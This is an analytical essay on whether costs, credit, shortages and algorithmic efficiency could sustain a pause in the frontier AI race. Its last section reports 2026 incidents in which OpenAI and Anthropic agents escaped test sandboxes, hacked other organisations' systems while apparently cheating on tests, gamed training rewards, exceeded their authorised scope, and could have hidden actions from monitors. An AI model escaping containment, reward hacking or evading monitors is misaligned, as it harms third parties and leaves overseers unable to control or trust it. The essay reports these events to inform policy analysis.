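The comparison holds better for a company thinking of quitting alone. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled after a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2, while Anthropic had pulled ahead in coding tools. A company that stopped improving its models for a year could therefore expect to lose customers within months. If every company stopped at once, each could keep its customers and continue to earn money from its existing data centres. But any of them could then win customers from the others by releasing a better model, so the companies face a prisoner's dilemma as long as new models sell for more than they cost.

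Once a data centre is built, the next training run is cheaper. About 65% of Alphabet's recent investment in technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest went on buildings that last up to forty years. A new run there costs electricity, wages and the rent customers would have paid for the same chips. That lost rent can be large when chips are scarce, and it is the only one of these costs that the company could turn into income by halting training.

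At the end of September, Alphabet also had $924 billion in purchase commitments and $152 billion in leases and other obligations. The total is more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026, though it also covers energy and equipment that Alphabet intends to sell. If Alphabet cannot cancel these contracts, much of next year's cost is already sunk.

### Pressure from shareholders and lenders

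For the first time in records going back to 2011, the biggest American technology companies are investing more cash than their businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies, including Oracle, generated a record $542.9 billion in cash and made capital investments of $556.9 billion (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*).

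The five companies cut spending elsewhere. They reduced share buybacks, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares, by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. Microsoft offered about 60,000 employees voluntary departure, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

Shareholders have noticed the spending. Alphabet lost almost 13% of its value, or $500 billion, the day after it reported its third-quarter results, and Amazon's shares fell by about 7% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Both companies had just confirmed their spending plans for 2026 and promised to spend more in 2027. Alphabet's fall was partly due to slower growth in Google's search business. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders control most of the votes, so other shareholders can sell their shares but can't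 order a cut in spending.

The same five companies sold over $370 billion of bonds between January and early November, about a fifth of all borrowing by American companies with good credit ratings, according to The Standard's *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*. Fitch's count is lower, at $277 billion by 11 November, but still more than double its figure for 2025. Lenders are also charging AI-linked companies more. In September these companies paid an average of about 1.15 percentage points more interest on their bonds than the government, compared with 0.78 for borrowers with good ratings generally, according to Reuters figures in the German article *Tech-Anleihen* (2026).

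A wider spread adds little to the cost of the race. When Meta sold a thirty-year bond in early November, its spread was 2.2 percentage points, about 0.9 points more than on a similar bond in April. On $25 billion of borrowing, the extra 0.9 points comes to $225 million a year, less than 0.2% of the $135 billion or more that Meta plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. Interest alone would change Meta's plans only if it borrowed far more or paid far higher rates.

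Lenders have more effect when they refuse to lend, and they refuse weak borrowers first. In October, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost a record $3.25 a year. OpenAI, which has no credit rating from the major agencies, has cut its latest funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time to commit. Patrizio (2026) reports in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* that the chipmaker Nvidia had offered to guarantee up to $250 billion of financing for an OpenAI data centre in Ohio but reduced its initial commitment to less than $120 billion.

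Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, suggests that credit may determine the pace of AI. He runs a large bond business at the investment company Invesco, so he is well placed to judge but also has a stake in the answer. Fitch expects AI investment to peak in 2027 and companies to reassess it over the following two years. But tighter credit would hit OpenAI well before Microsoft, whose business still generated more cash than it invested in the third quarter. In Richardson's terms, the drag is uneven, which makes a race hardest to stop. If OpenAI ran out of lenders, its rivals would have one fewer competitor and no reason to stop building.

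### Shortages and local opposition

Spending more doesn't always get a data centre built on time. Power shortages and other problems may delay 30% to 50% of the capacity planned for 2026 until 2027 or later, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which cites Business Insider. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that by mid-2026 builders had started only half of the sites due to open by December.

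Memory chips have also been in short supply. In December 2025 the manufacturer Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply data centres. AI companies were outbidding other buyers, so people buying memory for home computers were the first to lose supply.

Local opposition is harder to overcome with money. About two-thirds of Americans oppose building data centres, according to a New York Times/Siena poll cited by The Brussels Times (2026). The newspaper also reports that opponents blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the research group Data Center Watch counted at least 45 disrupted projects worth $68 billion. In November, Texas elected a governor, Gina Hinojosa, who had called for an immediate moratorium on data-centre development. That result and Democratic victories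 in states such as Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania could expose half of the proposed AI data-centre capacity in the United States to stricter scrutiny, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*.

OpenAI responded two days after the election by promising to pay for its own electricity, use less at peak times and set local hiring goals. It also said some of its projects might be delayed. Such promises turn opposition back into a financial cost that a company can pay in order to carry on.

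A company can't pay to get round a state moratorium on new data centres. The moratorium would also apply to every developer in the state, so none of them would have to trust the others to stop. But it would leave existing data centres running, which favours whoever built first, and developers could look for sites in other states or abroad.

### Cuts, delays and exits

Microsoft made the clearest cut. In October it lowered its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because companies building data centres for it were running late. Satellite images from 21 October showed that one site in Texas still lacked backup generators and cooling equipment, and a contractor in New Jersey had trouble getting permits for its generators. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply and the company would spend more than $50 billion in the following quarter, up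 from $45.2 billion.

Microsoft has also stopped renting some of Oracle's computers. According to a Bloomberg report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *Microsoft Pulls The Plug On Oracle AI Rental* (2026), the chips were an older generation that no longer met Microsoft's specifications. Huntington would have called this a qualitative race. Oracle replied that demand for its older chips remained strong.

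A cancelled data center lease can look like a retreat from AI spending even when both parties are pursuing other large deals. TensorWave, a cloud company, planned to lease up to 650 megawatts of capacity at a planned campus near Amarillo, Texas, but the parties missed the deadline for closing the deal. The developer then announced a 600-megawatt agreement with a larger, unnamed cloud company, but had not yet signed a lease. TensorWave, meanwhile, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts from other sites (ServerNews, *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, 2026).

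OpenAI looks more like a company losing ground. It missed its sales target and investors became more reluctant, but its spending accelerated. According to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026), it also postponed its stock-market listing, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed to concerns about AI safety. Some experts suspect that OpenAI was also worried about how the market would value a company with such large losses. Postponing a listing delays one source of money but doesn't limit what a company may build.

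In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow frontier development, and Altman endorsed the idea. The Brussels Times opinion piece accepts that their safety concerns are real but also sees a financial motive, because an agreed slowdown would suit American companies whose financing is getting harder. This explanation fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, which had much smaller losses and, two months after Amodei's call, held the largest stock-market listing on record. If money had been the main reason to slow down, OpenAI should have been the one to propose it.

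### Scarcity and choice

A shortage can slow a race for years without giving anyone a reason to keep it slow. Suppose two companies each want 100 megawatts of new capacity a year, and the grid can supply each with only 60 this year. If it can supply each with 140 next year, they will take all of it and end that year with the 200 megawatts they had planned. Analysts seem to expect something like this from Microsoft, since they forecast that its spending will rise from $170 billion to $205 billion in 2027.

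If rivals had chosen to hold back, they would be leaving available chips and power unused. There were signs of spare capacity by early December, when a headline in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) mentioned unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. But unsold servers could also mean that buyers were short of power or cash, or were waiting for newer chips. Lower rents also make the next training run cheaper for anyone who still wants one.

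Slower construction could still give governments time to negotiate, even though nobody chose it. It also gives companies more reason to get more out of the chips they already have. Meta says its Muse model takes a lot of compute to run, and expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

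## AI capability gains that cost little

If Meta meets that target, better software will give it a gain in one year that would otherwise require ten times as many chips. A limit on buying chips would not prevent such a gain. The sixth condition for cost to sustain a pause was that neither side can get the next gain cheaply by another route. AI developers can do so by improving their own methods, learning from a rival that is ahead, or using AI systems for AI research.

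Cost in this section means resources. The risks of an accident or of retaliation do not shrink when training gets cheaper.

Researchers describe these gains in terms of *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability each unit of compute yields. If a developer improves its methods so that a model needs a third of the computation it needed a year ago, 10,000 chips can do what 30,000 would have done with the old methods. The developer has tripled its effective compute without buying more chips. Despite the name, algorithmic efficiency also covers gains from better training data.

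### How fast training gets cheaper

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They fitted a formula relating a model's performance to its size, training data and date, and found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8 to 6.4 times.

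The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from later stages, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Studies of newer models include some of this later progress and give higher figures. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reports his own later estimate of about 6-fold a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. His best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold a year, though he says this guess could easily change from day to day.

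The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of a series of capability levels, Scher picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them. The line through those models shows how fast the compute needed to reach that level falls. The median across levels was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. He forecast a 20-fold reduction for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200.

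Scher's estimates of efficiency gains at individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year. Trends based on only a few models can be absurd. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and perhaps a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would rise 244 million-fold in a year. A critic of Scher's post suspected that two inefficient models, one of them Grok 3, explained his results. Scher removed both and got the same median, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still considered the method unreliable, but agreed that 3-fold a year was too low and predicted that the training compute needed for one capability level would fall about thirteenfold over the next year.

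The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Scher's figures describe how quickly the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Followers know that the level can be reached and can often learn from the model that reached it. A leader whose supply of chips stopped growing would have neither advantage, so Scher's figure of 16 times a year is a poor guide to how fast the leader would improve. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain at about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

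### Catching up with a frozen frontier

Suppose the leading developers agree to stop at today's level of capability, and a rival outside the agreement can use only a tenth of their training compute and never gets more. The rival reaches that level once its training efficiency has risen tenfold. If efficiency is multiplied by g each year, that takes ln 10 / ln g years.

| Efficiency gain per year | With a tenth of the compute | With a sixteenth |
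|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 4.9 years | 5.9 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 2.5 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 1.5 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 1.2 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.0 year |

A rival that can also buy chips catches up sooner. If its efficiency triples and its compute doubles each year, its effective compute grows sixfold a year, and it catches up in 1.3 years instead of 2.1. The leaders then have to choose between letting it pass them and ending the pause.

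Cheating on a pause also gets cheaper over time. A training run that costs $1 billion on the first day of the pause would cost about $4 million after five years if the compute it needs falls by a factor of 3 each year, after three years if the factor is 6, or after two years if it is 16. Any fall in chip prices would reduce the cost further. A cheater would want to exceed the frozen capability level, which costs more than matching it, but that cost falls too.

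In the trust dilemma set out earlier, a racing cost of 3 made restraint worthwhile for a side that trusted its rival, and a cost below 2 turned the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. If the whole cost were compute and efficiency tripled each year, the cost would fall from 3 to 2 in less than five months. Racing alone could then become the better choice even if both governments had kept their word and neither had changed its intentions. To keep restraint worthwhile, fear of an accident or of a rival's response would have to replace the lost compute cost.

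Inspectors who began by looking for data centres of a certain size would have to look for ones a third as large after a year, and a ninth as large after two. More parties would also have to agree. An agreement between the United States and China might at first cover every organisation able to train a frontier model, but a few years later it would also have to cover smaller countries, cloud companies that rent out chips, and perhaps universities. Ho argues that if efficiency rises fast enough, then soon after the best models can help a novice make a biological weapon, novices will be able to train such models themselves.

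### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the best-known example of catching up cheaply. In December 2024 it released its V3 model and said that training it had cost $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, which added step-by-step reasoning to V3. OpenAI had previewed o1, the first prominent reasoning model, only four months before R1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks, and investors who had expected AI to need ever more chips sold Nvidia's shares.

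The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's V3 is the price of the final training run, about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It excludes earlier experiments, salaries, data and the purchase of the chips. AI CERTs repeats an estimate that DeepSeek owned 60,000 advanced chips, which together could supply that much chip time in two days. DeepSeek's later figure of $294,000 for R1 covers only the extra training on top of V3.

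AI developers usually spend far more on experiments than on the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and reports similar proportions at Chinese companies. At that ratio, the computing behind DeepSeek's V3 would have cost closer to $56 million.

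DeepSeek did save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), another essay by Ho, estimates that training o1 took about ten times as much compute as training R1, though he calls the o1 figure speculative. A tenfold saving in four months is faster than any row of the table above. But it is a poor guide to the normal rate, because adding reasoning brought an unusually large one-off gain and DeepSeek could see that it worked. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* concludes that neither DeepSeek nor Kimi K2, a later Chinese model, is strong evidence that Chinese developers use compute more efficiently than American ones.

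The small figure still matters for a pause because it is close to the marginal cost for a developer that already has the chips, staff and training methods. DeepSeek had already paid for its experiments by the time V3 came out, and it then published its methods and let anyone download the model. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports an industry view that other Chinese developers keep up by starting from DeepSeek's model and closing the remaining gap with later stages of training.

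### Learning from the leader's models

Followers can also learn from models whose makers publish nothing. Toner (2026) told the US Senate's judiciary committee that *distillation* means prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. Toner described a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such interactions. Anthropic made the count itself, and it competes with the companies it accused.

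Distillation works best on a narrow set of skills and on models that are not too small. When DeepSeek trained other companies' models on R1's outputs, a version with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 94% on a mathematics benchmark, against 97% for R1. The smallest version, with 1.5 billion, scored 84%. On graduate-level science questions it scored 34%, less than half of R1's score. Ho concludes that distillation might cut the compute needed for a broad range of skills severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation also doesn't take much data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's model Claude.

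ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in December 2026 that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. The second figure starts from an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese counterparts. Based on past trends, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months, and the institute thinks distillation halves that lead.

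The 13 months fit the other estimates. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold, so a 16-fold gap equals 12 to 13 months of progress. Recovering half of that time is equivalent to a fourfold saving in compute, which agrees with Ho's "several times". But these estimates share assumptions, and the institute had only a few experiments, such as DeepSeek's, to judge how much distillation helps.

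ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting" for following close behind a leader, after the way a cyclist saves effort by riding behind another. A company a few months behind can also buy training data at a fraction of its original price, read about techniques that others have shown to work, hire people who know them, or steal secrets. The gap may be wider than release dates suggest, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk estimates that this adds about two months.

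Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, shows how hard it is to separate the causes of capability gains. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that Moonshot claimed K3 was comparable to the best American models, while a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities. The White House said that Moonshot had trained K3 using banned American chips in Thailand and data taken from American models. If all of this is true, K3 depended on hardware that an effective chip limit would have denied to Moonshot, so it was not a low-cost gain from clever methods.

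The White House has said that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, responds that this was no longer consistently true by April, citing the cybersecurity skills of GLM 5.1, a Chinese model.

American companies have begun to resist distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect accounts that harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers now collect 90–99% less data, but it expects them to find workarounds. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skills less, because many of the model's actions run on the customer's own computer, which can record them. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on programming, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million interactions Anthropic reported.

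### What followers lose when the leader stops

Distillation alone cannot take a follower beyond the model it copies. If the leaders stopped, followers could keep learning from the models that customers already use, but once they caught up, they would have to find further gains themselves. The arithmetic above is therefore more reliable for catching up to the leaders than for passing them. A rival that caught up in a year by copying might need much longer to move ahead.

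Catching up could also take longer than the present lag suggests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level from how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The usual estimate of seven months is for the first. During those seven months, the leader added chips and became more efficient. A follower with a fourfold gap in effective compute and no new chips would need about 15 months to close it if its efficiency tripled each year. If its training compute also grew at the leader's old pace, it would need six or seven months.

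In an ordinary race, better methods do not close the gap, because the leader can use them too. If both sides triple their efficiency, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. If anything, Ho expects companies with more compute to find new methods faster, because they can run more experiments and pay for the best researchers. Many of the largest advances, including reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

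The biggest training runs have also kept getting more expensive, even as it became cheaper to match each level of capability already reached. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running a model at a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Better methods cost money too, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and simulated tasks for training.

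The leader in an AI race can comply with the literal terms of a pause and still improve its training methods. If those methods become 3 times as efficient each year, then after three years it could train a model with 27 times the effective compute of its pre-pause model, without a larger training run. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, warns of such "overhangs" in an essay on restraint in AI development. He also describes "burning a lead", in which a developer that is ahead slows down alone and spends the time on safety. It can do this only for as long as its lead lasts, and efficiency gains by its competitors shorten that lead.

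### AI systems that do AI research

The cheapest way for AI developers to get the next capability gain may be to have AI do the research. A better model does more research, the research makes training and running models more efficient, and the same chips can then run more and better AI researchers. If this loop is strong enough, AI progress could keep accelerating without new chips or staff. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration, and others call it a software intelligence explosion. It would defeat any pause that relied on the cost of hardware.

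The companies report large effects. Cunningham and colleagues have collected several of their figures:

- Anthropic said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Its staff put their own productivity gain at roughly fourfold in a survey published with the model Claude Mythos Preview.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

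None of these figures measures research progress. More code can mean longer code, and a 100-fold rise may start from almost nothing. In a wider survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. People also misjudge such gains. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed that the tools had sped them up. The tools have improved a great deal since, so the trial is now better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about the effect of AI tools. In direct tests, the models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but they often fail at complex debugging.

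Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop must be for acceleration to sustain itself. They multiply three numbers: how much more efficient AI becomes when research effort rises by 1%, how much research effort rises when models improve, and how much models improve when efficiency rises. The product must be above one. From past data they take the first number to be 1 and the third to be 6.5, measuring improvement in points on an index of many benchmarks. The second number must therefore be more than 1/6.5, which means each extra point must raise research productivity by more than about 15%. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%.

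At Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9%, the product is about 0.6. A 10% gain in efficiency leads to another 6%, then 3.5%, and so on, like the rounds of reaction that die out in Richardson's equations. The loop therefore speeds up research but doesn't sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger, though, and their threshold for a self-sustaining loop depends on the disputed rate of efficiency gains. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency rose sixfold for the same growth in effort, the threshold would fall to about 9%, the same as their estimate. If it rose tenfold, as Ho estimates, the threshold would be about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to sustain itself.

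*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a different method and reaches a less reassuring result. Its model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of research it produces per unit of compute. Both must improve fast enough, because a fixed stock of chips has to be divided among more tasks as AI learns to do them, and efficiency gains alone still leave people to do the tasks that AI can't.

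Recent trends suggest that the first requirement is easily met, while the second is close to its threshold. The second requires efficiency to at least double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli estimates that it increases by a factor of 2.1, with a range from about 1.4 to 5.7. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the published estimates, and acceleration sustained itself in 49% of them. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

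### Whether a shortage of chips would slow the loop

Tadepalli's model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which he calls one of the biggest potential obstacles to such an acceleration. A thousand AI researchers may think of a thousand improvements in a morning, but if each takes a week to test on 10,000 chips, most of the improvements will have to wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can replace research compute. In their baseline model the two were good substitutes, so AI researchers could make up for a lack of chips. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, they found almost no substitution, so more labour would achieve little without more chips. Their data were limited, and the two models have opposite implications for a pause.

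Low-cost gains would also be harder to achieve if better methods pay off only in bigger training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained old and new designs at several sizes. The transformer, the modern design, was about 6 times as efficient as its predecessor in a very small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. Extrapolating to the size of recent frontier runs, they estimated that most of the efficiency gains since 2012 came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale, and very little from changes that help equally at any size.

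According to Tadepalli's summary of that study, the gains that do not depend on scale came to a factor of about 2.6 over eleven years, or 9% a year. If a pause froze the size of training runs and left only those gains, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need more than 25 years to catch up, so a limit on training size would slow progress very effectively.

That is probably far too hopeful. The experiments were small and did not test improvements in data or in the later stages of training, where developers have recently focused much of their effort. The extrapolation also covers five orders of magnitude. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. He still thinks the findings make a software explosion less likely than he had believed, because earlier studies credited researchers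 with gains that came from larger training runs. But he gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which efficiency rises 100,000-fold in a year.

### Which limits cheap gains undermine

AI developers can keep making progress more easily under a limit on spending than under other limits. Each year, a dollar spent on the largest training runs has bought about twice as much computation as the year before. If algorithmic efficiency also triples each year, a fixed budget buys five or six times as much effective compute as it did the year before.

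A limit on the size of training runs works somewhat better, because it doesn't depend on the price of chips. To hold capability steady while efficiency tripled each year, regulators would have to cut the permitted size by two-thirds annually, to 1/81 of the original after four years. They would have to guess the rate of improvement, and if they planned for a tripling and efficiency instead grew sixfold each year, the effective compute they allowed would double annually. Lower limits would also restrict developers who had never been near the frontier. If the 10% figure for OpenAI is typical, the limit would leave about nine-tenths of a company's research compute available for experiments that make the permitted runs more productive. SALT I left a similar gap by limiting missile launchers but not warheads.

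Limiting total compute closes off more of these routes. Companies use the same chips to train models, run experiments and run AI researchers, so under a limit, more of one means less of another. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, the limit would slow the discovery of new methods as well as their use, though if their first is right, AI researchers could get around much of it. Governments can count chips more easily than they can track ideas, and Carlsmith points out that chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments some leverage. Companies would still find ways to use the chips they already own more efficiently, so the limit can lengthen a pause but not make it permanent.

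A limit on automated research would address the loop directly. Tadepalli suggests that policymakers who want to slow AI should target efficiency. In his central case, cutting the returns to efficiency research by about 6% is enough to prevent self-sustaining acceleration, but at the top of his range it would take about 60%. Enforcement would be difficult because an AI system improving a training method uses the same chips as one writing software for a customer, so inspectors would have to see what the chips were doing. Someone could also remember a discovery and take it elsewhere.

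Limits on deployment, meaning the release of models to customers, slow developers that are behind. ChinaTalk reckons that if American developers held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. But developers can still use the models they withhold for research, so limits on deployment are better at protecting a lead than at stopping a race.

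## The OpenAI and Anthropic pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their AI training after their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into other organisations' computer systems. Neither company had run short of money or chips. In this section, "cost" therefore means the accidents and the time and money the companies spent dealing with them.

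Most of the halted work was *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns a reward when it succeeds. A model can also learn to earn the reward by cheating. If it is good at hacking, it may cheat by attacking the system that grades its work.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the models escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently trying to cheat on the test.

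OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, and soon resumed with restrictions. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The public learned of this halt on 18 August, after it had ended, from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold at that time.

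OpenAI had also found that its next model, Astra, might be able to attack well-defended systems without human help, a capability its safety policy rates "critical". On 7 August it said it would slow Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over hacking risks.

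The large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experiments stayed on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained on more than 100,000 chips in its largest training run so far (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The run OpenAI had held back longest was for later versions of Astra, so that delay would affect future models.

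OpenAI said the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, so even the higher estimate equals only about three hours of its cash burn.

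OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models during training and testing, and estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used for the monitored work. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, two months of progress would offset that. The overhead works a little like Costanza's tax on new weapons, because a company can avoid it by not training, but a rival can also avoid it by not monitoring its models.

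It is unclear how voluntary the first pause was. Some safety experts told Fortune that the models might have crossed a line at which OpenAI's own policy required it to pause development. If they were right, OpenAI was keeping an earlier promise. It has since begun rewriting the policy.

### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, a broader halt than the first.

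The public learned of the pause five days later, within hours of OpenAI disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer. Many reports attributed the pause to those earlier incidents, but OpenAI said the September escape had prompted it. OpenAI also said it would resume training only when confident in additional safeguards and expected to need more pauses as the technology developed, according to the Norwegian article *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

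Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that OpenAI dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI had released a later version, GPT-6.2, by the end of November.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and errors in OpenAI's services that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and restarted training on 1 October, 11 days after stopping (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It announced the restart on 23 October, so for three weeks a rival relying on public statements would have thought training was still paused.

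OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without access to the live internet and says it will continue to do so until safeguards improve, according to EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*. The restriction makes the models less capable, since they learn to browse through practice. METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, reported finding further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

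### What Anthropic stopped

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. An outside company running hacking tests had left its test environment connected to the internet by mistake. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model, Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests.

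Anthropic halted hacking tests of unreleased models by outside groups and briefly halted its own tests. For several weeks, it also stopped using its higher-risk training environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practises on. The tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some high-risk environments remained closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

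| Company | What stopped | Beginning | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | After the July attack | Two weeks later |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement-learning run | By 18 August | 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October |
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models | After the July incidents | By 31 August |
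| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | After the July incidents | Mostly by 31 August |

Pausing the tests probably required little sacrifice. The blog post *Anthropic has some alignment problems* considers the training pause more important and plausibly a much greater sacrifice, but notes that neither company stopped altogether.

Anthropic had already slowed some of its work before these incidents. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and withdrew more than 10% of the environments for repairs. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures may have cost more than the August pause, but Anthropic had commercial reasons for them, since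 a model that cheats in training is a worse product and poor security makes a model easier to steal.

### Whether the restraint was mutual

On 14 August Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the companies as diverging. But Anthropic had probably closed its higher-risk training environments by then, since it later said it had closed them for several weeks after the July incidents.

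For part of August, then, both companies seem to have held back some training without saying so publicly. They were responding separately to similar accidents, so this was not mutual restraint. A company that wanted its rival to reciprocate would announce a pause on the first day and let the rival check it.

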